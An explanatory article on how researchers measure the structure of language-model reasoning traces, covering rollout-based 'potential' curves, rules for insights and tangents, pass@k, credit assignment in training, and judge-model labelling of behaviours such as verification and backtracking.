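# Measuring reasoning behaviour in the chain-of-thought traces of language models

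## What a reasoning trace is and how its structure can be measured

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Before answering a hard question, many current models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, that includes equations, plans, false starts and corrections. This text between the question and the final answer is the model's *reasoning trace*, or trace for short.

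Traces resemble a person's scratch paper, and people tend to read them that way. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its researchers pointed out places where the text broke off with a word like "Wait" and then switched to a better approach, which became known as "aha moments". A few examples can't show whether these moments improve the answer, so researchers have tried to measure the shape of a trace, including how often it jumps ahead, wanders off, gets on the right track only at the end, or progresses steadily. How to interpret these measurements depends on how the trace was produced, which kind of model wrote it, and where the researcher cut it.

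### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one *token*, a word or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The next draw depends on the text so far. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, write this as c_t ~ LM(· | c_<t, x), where x is the question, c_<t is everything written so far and c_t is the next token. Because each draw affects all the later ones, two attempts at the same question can start with the same sentence, then take different approaches, such as setting up an equation or trying small cases, and reach different answers.

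An experimenter can give a model a question and a *prefix*, which is a trace cut off at some point, and have the model continue from there. A *rollout* is one sampled continuation from a prefix to a final answer. A *restart* is a new attempt with no prefix.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens become the original odds raised to the power 1/T. If one token is four times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is sixteen times as probable at 0.5, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely token. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. At 0.95, the software draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Bachmann and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, as did Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) in *Thought Anchors*, a study of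 which sentences in a trace influence the rest.

These settings can change results considerably. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on competition problems and found that changing the temperature alone could shift accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. On small sets of problems, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws, could shift accuracy by about as much.

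A token limit caps how much the model may write. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer usually counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was promising. In rollouts, if the limit applied only to new tokens, a model that starts from a long prefix would get more total room than one that starts from scratch. Bachmann and colleagues therefore counted the prefix toward their limit of about 32,000 tokens per attempt.

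All of these measurements require access to the trace itself. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACES* that many closed models, including OpenAI's o3, show users only summaries of their reasoning, and that a summary cannot be used as a prefix of the original trace. The measurements therefore come mostly from models that anyone can download, many of them small.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

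A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Further training on requests and good replies turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*, which does what a user asks but has had no special training to reason at length. A *reasoning-trained model* has had that training, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it gets a checkable answer right, or through imitating the traces of another model trained that way.

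The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI contains all three kinds, built on common base models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3* that Olmo 3 Instruct gives short, direct replies, while Olmo 3 Think writes a long trace first. Another variant, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Even this variant starts from a model that has been trained on reasoning, because the developers mixed thinking traces into a late stage of the base model's training to prepare it for later training.

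Papers often use these names loosely, especially "base", which many researchers apply to whatever model they started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues list Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the "base" of several reasoning-trained models. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) even includes Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning-trained model, among its "Base" checkpoints. "Non-reasoning" is also used loosely. Bachmann and colleagues apply it to Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and state only in the captions to two coding examples that the Qwen2.5 model used there was an Instruct version. Their comparison is probably between instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models, which is a narrower contrast than "non-reasoning" suggests.

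A model's type also differs from the mode it runs in. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with long thinking switched on or off. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran Qwen3-1.7B both ways. With thinking off, it wrote a much shorter trace, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were the same. A difference between the two modes is therefore not evidence about what reasoning training does to a model.

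### The benchmarks and pass@k

Most of this research uses mathematics problems because a program can check the final answer. Three sets of problems are common. GSM8K has school-level word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic. MATH-500 has 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a harder contest for strong secondary-school students, with 30 problems a year whose answers are whole numbers. Traces are longer on harder problems. Belkhiter and colleagues found that one reasoning-trained model with 14 billion parameters averaged 14 paragraphs per trace on GSM8K, 95 on MATH-500 and 469 on AIME.

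AIME has only 30 problems, so one extra success moves the score by more than three percentage points. Strong models rarely fail on the easier sets; the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think gets 96% on MATH, against 81% on AIME 2024. If a model nearly always succeeds from a restart, no step in its trace can raise its chances much, so Bachmann and colleagues concentrate on AIME.

The benchmarks also show what a loose use of "base" can cost. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500 the true base model scored 64%, the instruction-tuned version 83%, and a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces 94%. Someone who mistook the instruction-tuned model for the base would see a gain of 11 points where the gain over the base is 30. (The first two models also had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, against some 32,000 for the third, so training does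 not account for the whole gap with certainty.)

Many papers report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over the problems. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five. Five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so pass@5 for that problem is about 0.67. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows by simulation. The usual remedy is to make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

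pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten attempts, two of them right, this gives a pass@5 of 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, whereas the simple formula gives 0.67.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so it measures what a model can solve more than how reliably it does so. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation*, one run of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 got 44% of its attempts right but solved 77% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. A lucky guess also counts as much as a proof, because the checker tests only the final answer.

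### Where to cut a trace

Researchers have to define a step before they can say that something happened at one. Belkhiter and colleagues surveyed the options and found no agreed definition. The candidates range from a single token, which is exact but rarely means anything alone, to a paragraph. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because, they argue, sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning moves. Most researchers split traces at blank lines, because models tend to leave one between thoughts. This rule is convenient, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that some models use single line breaks, or few breaks of any kind. Other researchers split at cue words such as "Now" or "So", or ask a second model to divide the trace.

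The rule for splitting a trace into units affects the counts. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that splitting 100 traces by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the number of units per trace from 112 to 182, and the share of units containing a single kind of mental process from 73% to 89%. Similarly, when *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) split traces at cue words, a new list of cue words raised the average from 22.5 segments to 33.5. Figures such as "checks per trace" or "steps per solution" therefore mean little unless the splitting rule is known.

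Bachmann and colleagues divide every trace into 20 chunks of equal length, regardless of wording. This makes traces of different lengths easy to plot together, but their chunks are not comparable. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so a twentieth of one would be roughly seven sentences. Olmo 3 Think writes some 17,500 tokens on a typical AIME problem, and a twentieth of that is closer to 30 sentences. A sharp change "within one chunk" may therefore reflect one idea in the shorter trace and a page of algebra in the longer one. This affects any comparison between reasoning-trained models and other models, because reasoning-trained models write longer traces.

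### Two ways to measure structure

Once the trace is in pieces, there are two quite different things to do with them.

One way to measure a trace's structure is to label its content. A person or, far more often, another language model acting as judge assigns each piece of the trace to a category such as planning, calculation or self-checking. The judge may also label the trace as a whole. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether each trace changed strategy midway. Labelling is practical at large scale, and they applied it to a million traces.

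The other is to test how each piece of text affects the model's chance of reaching the correct answer, regardless of what the text says. The experimenter cuts the trace after each piece and has the model continue many times from each prefix. The share of these rollouts that end in the correct answer estimates the prefix's *potential*, its probability of leading to success. The experimenter attributes any change in potential between two cuts to the text between them. This method requires many rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 for every sentence, or more than 14,000 for a trace of average length.

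The two methods can give different results for the same step. In the example below, the task is to find the sum of the squares of two numbers whose sum is 6 and whose product is 4. The problem, trace, labels and counts are all invented.

| Step in the trace | Label from a judge | Correct rollouts out of 100, after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numbers x and y, so x + y = 6 and xy = 4. | Setting up | 40 |
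| 2. Squaring the sum gives x² + 2xy + y² = 36. | Calculation | 90 |
| 3. Wait, maybe I should solve for x and y first. | Change of approach | 90 |
| 4. No need: 2xy = 8, so x² + y² = 36 − 8 = 28. | Calculation, answer | 100 |

Someone counting behaviours would pick out step 3, the only line that sounds like reflection. But in the rollouts, the model was as likely to succeed before the "Wait" as after it. Step 2, which the judge labelled routine calculation, raised the chance of success by 50 points, because most continuations from there avoid the messy square roots that come from solving for x and y. Both measurements are correct, since the label describes the kind of sentence and the rollouts measure its effect on this model's chance of success. A stronger model that solved the problem every time it was restarted would score 100 on all four lines, so its rollouts would show no structure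 in the same text.

Du and colleagues found a geometry solution in which the model twice announced a search for an error, in nearly the same words. The first announcement did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from such evidence. Bachmann and colleagues hold that resampling reveals real insights, which raise the chance of success, and real tangents, which lower it. Others, including Gandhi and colleagues in their 2025 work on "cognitive behaviours", treat habits that can be labelled in the text, such as checking and backtracking, as signs of reasoning skill. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found changes of strategy in only about 6% of traces and seldom saw them help, and they conclude that visible revisions rarely account for a model's success.

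The views differ on four questions. Should the chance of success rise steadily through a good trace, or are flat stretches and reversals normal? Can a reader, human or machine, tell from the words alone which steps matter? When the chance of success suddenly jumps, has the model found something, guessed, or just had enough tokens left to finish? Do reasoning-trained models reason differently on mathematics, or mostly write more?

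## Measuring progress by resampling from partial traces

In an ICLR 2026 paper, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple estimated the potential at regular points along traces from six models. They conclude that its rises and falls show which parts of a trace help, and that most of the difficulty of a competition problem comes from a few key steps. The model could get the long stretches between those steps right on almost any attempt.

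### The potential and its estimate

The potential is the chance that a rollout from a given prefix succeeds. With y for the answer that the rollout reaches and y* for the correct answer, the potential of the prefix c_<t is

pot(c_<t; x) = P(y = y*), where the rest of the trace and y come from LM(· | c_<t, x)

Nobody can compute this exactly, because the model could continue in far too many ways, so Bachmann and colleagues estimate it from N rollouts:

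pot_N(c_<t; x) = (number of rollouts with y = y*) / N

They set N to 128 and use the sampling settings and token limit given earlier. If 32 of the 128 rollouts are correct, the estimate is 25%.

The potential of a prefix is also the average of the potentials after each possible next step, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model sets up an equation nine times in ten, which leaves it with a 52% chance of success, and otherwise tries small cases, which leaves it with a 32% chance. Its potential before this step is 0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 32% = 50%. Setting up the equation therefore raises the potential by only two percentage points, even if it is the cleverest step in the solution, because the model was already likely to do it.

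The same arithmetic explains why a large rise is informative. Suppose the potential rises from 8% to 50% over one chunk. At most 16% of attempts from the point before it could have produced a chunk that good, because otherwise the potential there would have been above 8%. A sharp rise therefore marks a step that helps and that most attempts miss, which is a reasonable definition of an insight and doesn't depend on how the text sounds.

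A flat stretch is harder to interpret. Bachmann and colleagues point out that it may contain work the model can do reliably but can't skip, such as a long multiplication. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out another limit: the potential measures how often continuations of a prefix reach the right answer, not how much the prefix helps compared with a fresh start.

With 128 rollouts, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is at most 4.4 percentage points for one estimate and about 6 points for the difference between two. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a rise of 40 points, but it could produce a fall of 10, which matters for one of the rules below.

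Restarting the model from a prefix is a less obvious source of error. The experimenter feeds the prefix back to the model as text, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that this can differ from resuming the original run with its internal state intact. It recommends repeating the same measurement without changes to see how much the results vary.

### Four rules for describing a curve

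Plotting the potential against the position in the trace gives a curve. To count the shapes of these curves, Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They kept only the attempts with a correct answer, and they left out problems that the model always solved. They then cut each trace into 20 chunks and applied four rules. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an invented curve with these 20 values, in per cent:

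5, 6, 5, 8, 50, 52, 48, 20, 18, 22, 25, 66, 70, 72, 75, 74, 80, 85, 95, 100

| Property | Rule | Invented curve |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | The potential rises by at least 40 points between neighbouring chunks. The last two steps do not count. | Yes: from 8 to 50, and from 25 to 66 |
| Tangent | The potential falls by at least 30 points, not necessarily at once. | Yes: from 52 to 18 over three chunks |
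| Late spike | The potential is below 5% at the second-to-last point. | No: it is 95% there |
| Monotone | The potential never falls by more than 10 points between neighbouring chunks. | No: it falls from 48 to 20 |

The largest single fall in the invented curve is 28 points, so the trace counts as having a tangent only because the rule for tangents adds up falls over several chunks. The rule for insights counts only the gain within a single chunk, so a potential that climbed from 10% to 35% and then to 60% would contain no insight, despite gaining 50 points in two chunks. Because the rules differ, it is unsafe to compare the two rates directly, for instance to conclude that a model has more tangents than insights.

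A trace can also contain a tangent and still count as monotone. For example, ten successive falls of three points each add up to 30 points, but no single fall exceeds the 10-point limit.

The second insight in the invented curve, from 25 to 66, mostly recovers the potential lost during the tangent. A trace that goes off on a tangent and recovers has an extra chance to be counted as having an insight. If a model starts a problem with a 70% chance of success, its trace can't be counted as having one unless its potential first drops to 60% or lower. The share of traces with an insight therefore depends on both how hard the problems are for the model and how it solves them.

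Chance error affects the rule for monotone traces most. If a trace's true potential is 50% throughout, and it is measured with 128 rollouts at each of 20 points, chance alone would produce at least one measured fall of more than 10 percentage points about two times in three. At a true potential of 10%, this would happen less than one time in ten. Counts of monotone traces are therefore probably too low, particularly for problems that a model solves about half the time.

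The 5% limit for a late spike means that at most six of the 128 rollouts succeed when nearly the whole trace is in place. Bachmann and colleagues raised the limit to 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, where random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

They report that 36% to 62% of the correct traces contain an insight, depending on the model. This is good evidence that sharp rises are common on hard problems, but weaker evidence that difficulty always comes from a few key steps, because in most of the models about half or more of the correct traces had no rise that large.

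### What a curve costs

Rollouts from the start of a trace must write nearly all of it again, while rollouts from near the end write almost nothing. On average each one writes about half a trace, so for a trace of T tokens the total is roughly

tokens = rollouts × chunks × T / 2

With 128 rollouts and 20 chunks, the rollouts total 1,280 times the length of the trace. A short solution of 600 tokens requires about 770,000 tokens of rollouts. A trace of 17,500 tokens, typical of Olmo 3 Think on AIME, requires more than 22 million. If a model with traces of that length solved half of its 3,840 attempts at AIME 2024, a curve for each correct trace would take about 43 billion tokens. Software that stores the computation for a shared prefix reduces the computation needed, since it processes the prefix once for all 128 rollouts, but the model still has to generate the new tokens.

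Because resampling uses so many tokens, researchers have to choose between fine detail and many traces. The appendix to Bachmann and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the number of chunks per trace, giving 20 where it defines the four rules and 15 where it discusses compute. Using 15 instead of 20 would save a quarter of the tokens but make each chunk a third longer, so a rise of 40 points could more easily occur within one chunk. They used about 50 chunks for most of their plots of single traces.

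The measurement soon becomes too coarse when it uses fewer samples. In *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, Hou, Li and You (2026) define a step's progress as a pair of numbers: the change in the chance of success, and the number of tokens the step saves later minus the step's own length. Their example uses ten samples before and after each step. The changes in accuracy are all −0.1, 0 or +0.1, and a change of 0.1 is a single rollout. The length figures are more informative. For example, one step that rechecked an earlier definition did not change the chance of success but added about 600 tokens to the expected total.

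### Reading the text beside the curve

The most persuasive evidence for the potential is a set of traces that Bachmann and colleagues annotated by hand, with the potential plotted next to the text. In one, Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, works on a problem in which a radius depends on the sides of a box. The potential climbs steadily while the model expresses the radius in terms of the sides and sets up the quantity to minimise. It drops sharply when the model turns to the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM), which gives a lower bound for an average. The inequality is true, but no box in this problem attains the bound, so treating the bound as the minimum gives the wrong answer.

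In this trace the model ignored the bound and went on. The curve drops because many of the other rollouts did not ignore it. The potential then recovers in two large steps, one when the model observes that two of the sides must be equal and the other when it finds the root of a cubic equation. A mathematician would probably pick out the same two lines as the ideas that solve the problem.

The AM-GM passage shows that a tangent need not contain a mistake, but some tangents do. In a trace from Llama 3.1 8B, the potential dips when the model fails to account for 17 being odd, an error it later corrects. The rule does not distinguish a valid method that happens not to work from an error, since both lower the chance of success.

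A problem about a walk shows where the potential and human intuition part. Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop for t minutes. At s kilometres per hour the outing takes 4 hours, and at s + 2 it takes 2 hours 24 minutes. The task is to find how long it takes at s + ½. Subtracting the two conditions removes the coffee break:

9/s − 9/(s + 2) = 1.6, so s(s + 2) = 11.25 and s = 2.5

That is the hard part for most people. Putting s = 2.5 back into the first condition gives 9/2.5 = 3.6 hours of walking, which leaves 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, for coffee. At 3 kilometres per hour the walk takes 3 hours, so the total time including coffee is 204 minutes.

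In the annotated trace, the potential rises only a little while the model sets up the equations and solves for s, and far more during the simple substitution at the end. This is because most rollouts from the beginning find s, but many of them then make a mistake when solving for t. Large rises in the potential therefore mark the steps where this model tends to fail, which need not be the steps that contain the mathematical idea. (The paper's text attributes this trace to Qwen2.5-7B, but the caption attributes it to the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.)

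Bachmann and colleagues call a sharp rise without an evident mathematical reason a *jump*. The box problem ends with one, at a piece of simple arithmetic that the model often gets wrong even though it has just done harder arithmetic reliably. Their strangest example comes from another AIME problem. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, Bob lists every set whose largest element is in A, and his list has 2,024 sets. The task is to find the sum of the elements of A. For each element a there are 2^(a−1) sets with a as the largest element, so these powers of two must add up to 2,024. There is only one way to write a number as a sum of different powers of two, which is its binary form:

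2024 = 2¹⁰ + 2⁹ + 2⁸ + 2⁷ + 2⁶ + 2⁵ + 2³

The elements of A are therefore 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and their sum is 55. The potential stays flat while Qwen2.5-7B derives the equation, and rises when the model reaches the step where the binary form determines the exponents. It rises again at the word "corresponding", just before the model lists the elements. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that this word commits the model to writing out the values. In continuations without it, the model tended to do needless calculation and arrive at wrong values.

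Jumps like this make it harder to interpret the curve as showing reasoning in the human sense. They also show why measuring is useful, since a person reading the solution would not have marked "corresponding" as an important word.

The annotated traces are limited evidence. Bachmann and colleagues took nearly all of them from models that write short solutions, because the traces of reasoning-trained models were too long to annotate this way. They also knew where each curve rose when they explained the text, and readers who know that a passage matters can usually find something notable in it. A stricter test would have readers mark the important steps without seeing the curve.

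### Searching for a trace in which every chunk helps

If ordinary traces stall and go backwards, the same model may be able to write a better one. Bachmann and colleagues search for such a trace in steps. Starting from the question alone, they sample several candidate chunks of a fixed length and estimate the potential after each. They add the candidate with the highest potential to the prefix and sample again from there, until the chosen chunk contains the answer.

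On two problems from AIME 2025, the potential of the optimised traces rises almost without interruption. In the ordinary traces for the same problems, the potential stays flat for a long time in one and falls before recovering in the other. The optimised text is also more concise. In one example from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the potential rises slowly through routine steps and then sharply when the model derives that a certain number must divide 56.

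The steady rise is partly a product of the method. The potential of a prefix is the average over the chunks that could follow, so the best of several candidates will usually have at least as high a potential as the current prefix. With unlimited candidates, one would state the correct answer and the search would choose it immediately, which would defeat its purpose. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that limiting the number of candidates avoided it in practice.

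The search also needs the correct answer to score the candidates, so it can't solve a new problem. With n candidates, it takes n times as much compute as an ordinary curve, and the steps must run one after another. Bachmann and colleagues therefore offer it only as a proof of concept. It shows that, for at least some problems, the detours in a trace are unnecessary and small models can write a direct solution, though they rarely do.

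### Stability: how settled an answer is

The potential does not show which wrong answers a model is likely to reach. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also measure the *stability* of a prefix, which is the share of rollouts that end in the same answer as the original trace, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the original trace ended in 12 but the correct answer is 15. If 60 of 100 rollouts end in 12 and 30 end in 15, the stability is 60% and the potential is 30%. When the original trace ends in the correct answer, the two measures are equal.

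In the examples that Bachmann and colleagues plot from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones. The stability curves of correct and incorrect traces looked alike, and the model sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early. An answer that stays the same throughout a trace is therefore no sign that the answer is correct.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks how the share of each final answer changes from one prefix to the next. This would distinguish a model whose answers split between two options from one whose answers scatter across many, even if both have a potential of 30%. Neither this measurement nor stability requires knowing the correct answer, so researchers can apply both to unsolved problems.

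### Earlier uses of the same estimate

Reinforcement learning researchers have estimated the same quantity for decades under the name *value*, as Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge. The value of a state is the reward an agent can expect if it continues from there. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability of a correct answer, which is the potential. The *advantage* of a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

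Values help with credit assignment, which means working out which of a model's thousands of tokens earned a reward that arrives only at the end. One solution is to restart the model from the middle of a task, and Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) note in *VinePPO* that language makes this unusually easy. The experimenter only has to feed in the partial text, whereas in most settings they can't return an agent to the middle of a task.

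Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, already described the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". They wanted to train a reward model, which scores each step of a solution, without paying people to label the steps. For every step, they had a model finish the solution eight times, then labelled the step either with the share of correct completions or with whether any of the eight was correct. They trained on the yes-or-no labels because these were convenient, although they are crude, since a partial solution with only a 10% chance of leading to the correct answer gets a "yes" 57% of the time. Training against the resulting scores still raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

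Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead searched for the first error in a wrong solution by repeated halving. They ran rollouts from the midpoint. If any were correct, they searched the second half next, and otherwise the first. For a 64-step solution, this takes about six sets of rollouts instead of 64. The method let them collect 1.5 million step labels.

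The shortcut relies on the assumption that a solution is sound up to some point and lost afterwards, which the annotated traces put in doubt. A model that can notice its own mistakes will often succeed from a prefix that contains one. When it does, the search misses the mistake and marks a later step as the error. A high potential means that this model can still reach the answer from the prefix, even if some steps in the prefix are wrong.

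Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that training should reward the change in the chance of success rather than its level. In their example, one step starts from a promising position and lowers the chance by 5 points, while another starts from a poor position and raises it by 20 points. A system that selects steps only by level keeps the harmful step and discards the useful one. Bachmann and colleagues' rules are also based on changes, for the same reason.

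Setlur and colleagues also showed that the choice of model for writing the rollouts strongly affects how informative they are. A very strong model succeeds from both good and bad steps, and a very weak one fails from both, so neither model's rollouts show which steps are good. The most informative model succeeds after some steps and fails after others, and it can be weaker than the model that wrote the solution. A potential curve therefore depends on both the text and the model that completes it. Two models' curves may differ because their traces differ or because one model is better at finishing whatever it is given.

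### Do a few steps carry most of the difficulty?

Some of these earlier projects also provide evidence, independent of the Apple team, that only a few steps matter. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the advantage of each step in solutions to a subset of MATH problems and found that most steps barely changed the chance of success. In their example solution, one step is critical, and the model always finishes correctly after it. However, most steps had little effect partly because some of the problems will have been too easy or too hard for any ordinary step to make much difference.

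The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on Microsoft's model, gives the most detailed picture. It estimates the chance of success after every token of a solution that GPT-4o wrote to a MATH problem, using 529 completions each time. GPT-4o's chance at the outset was 31%. It jumped when the model wrote "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, instead of the most likely word, "product". A few tokens later, writing "(a" made failure likely again. The report calls such tokens *pivotal* and notes that they are often not errors. In one example, the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied than when it multiplied both sides of an equation by each denominator in turn, although both methods are valid.

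To find pivotal tokens with less computation, the Phi-4 team used a search much like that of Luo and colleagues. It repeatedly splits a solution and drops any segment whose start and end have nearly the same chance of success. A rise and an equal fall within one segment cancel out, so the search misses both. According to the report, the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves in nearly one direction throughout the solution. The reversals in Bachmann and colleagues' curves suggest that this condition is often not met.

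Tokens with as large an effect as "negative" seem to be rare. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved only some of the time. For each problem, they chose a point in one trace where the model was especially uncertain about the next token, then ran 128 rollouts from every token with a probability of at least 1%. The success rates of the best and worst candidates differed by 7.3 points on average, and by more than 14.1 points in only a tenth of cases. Some of this modest gap is chance error, because the highest and lowest of several noisy estimates will differ even when the true values are equal.

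This supports the view that most choices matter little, since the problems were neither too easy nor too hard for a difference to appear. It also suggests that the important unit is generally larger than a token. A rise of 40 points over a twentieth of a trace may come from one decisive choice, as with "negative", or from many small ones that happened to go well, and we can't tell which from a curve measured at only 20 places.

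### Rollouts in training

If the potential identifies steps that matter, training a model on those steps should improve it, and two studies suggest that it does. The Phi-4 developers paired pivotal tokens that raised the chance of success with alternatives that lowered it, and trained the model to prefer the tokens that raised it. This stage of training also included a small amount of other data. After it, the model's score rose from 77.1% to 80.5% on MATH and from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Kazemnejad and colleagues used rollouts to assign credit during reinforcement learning and overtook the standard method in as little as a third of the time, even though each round of training was generally slower.

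The standard method replaces rollouts with a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the value of any prefix. *TPPO* (Futing Wang, Chenxi Li and colleagues, 2026) compared critics with rollouts and found that they predicted the direction of change correctly 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, about as often as a coin toss would. In one solution, the model went from a correct step to the false claim that "the only solution is x=0". Rollouts showed that this claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic predicted a slight rise. Some of the poor score is unavoidable, because when the potential hardly changes, the direction measured by rollouts is mostly noise. But critics did little better when Wang and colleagues restricted the comparison to changes that stood out from the noise.

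Their own critic adds up a contribution from each token instead of judging every prefix from scratch. It raised accuracy on the clearer changes only from about 51% to 54%, but models trained with it scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on a range of reasoning tests than models trained with the standard critic.

Other recent methods still use rollouts but limit the compute spent on them. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model reads the record of a task and proposes a segment that may have been decisive. Rollouts from just before and just after the segment then determine whether it receives credit. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) returns the model to an earlier point in its trace and has it write the next thought again. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*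 (2026) uses a small model for the rollouts, since the estimates need only be accurate enough to rank candidate steps from the same prefix.

Even rationed rollouts are too slow for monitoring a model while it works. For this reason, *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) classes the potential as an after-the-fact measure and instead tracks the model's uncertainty about its next token, which takes only a single pass through the trace to compute. Hou and colleagues also gave up measuring progress directly. They steer the model's internal state towards the region where concise solutions tend to lie, and use that region as a proxy for the steps that rollouts would have identified.

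## Labelling and counting behaviours in the text

Labels show only what kind of step a model took, while rollouts show only how much the step helped. The main argument that counts of labelled behaviours matter is that the behaviours a model shows before reinforcement learning seem to affect how much it gains from that training.

### Four habits that help a model learn

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

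To explain the gap, Gandhi and colleagues counted four behaviours:

- *Verification* is checking an intermediate result.
- *Backtracking* is explicitly giving up an approach after noticing that it fails.
- *Subgoal setting* is breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- *Backward chaining* is working from the desired result towards the given numbers.

A judge model (GPT-4o-mini) counted the distinct occurrences of four behaviours in each trace, using a separate question with examples for each behaviour. Before training, all four behaviours were more common in Qwen than in Llama. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common, while both behaviours stayed rare in Llama.

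Two models differ in many ways, so this correlation proves little by itself. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of them, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. After this priming, Llama matched or overtook Qwen. When the priming examples contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help. Incorrect solutions that displayed the same behaviours worked as well as correct ones.

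In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with material from web pages about mathematics instead of Countdown puzzles. They selected one set of pages rich in the four behaviours and another with few of them, and had a model rewrite both sets as questions with worked reasoning. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other before the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen when primed with the behaviour-rich set, but improved little when primed with the other.

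A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful attempts. If a model never abandons a failing approach, its successful attempts contain no examples of doing so for training to strengthen.

The experiment with web pages is the more convincing of the two, because both sets of pages contained mathematical reasoning and differed mainly in the behaviours. Together, the experiments are good evidence that habits visible in the text affect what a model can learn. But both used 3-billion-parameter models on a puzzle that people usually solve by trial and error, where backtracking is almost the whole method. They also measured how much a model learned, not whether a particular check in a trace helped.

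### From a trace to a count

Researchers first write a codebook that defines the labels. They then split each trace into pieces, have a judge model label them, and compare some of the judge's labels with labels assigned by people. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe each stage in detail in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*.

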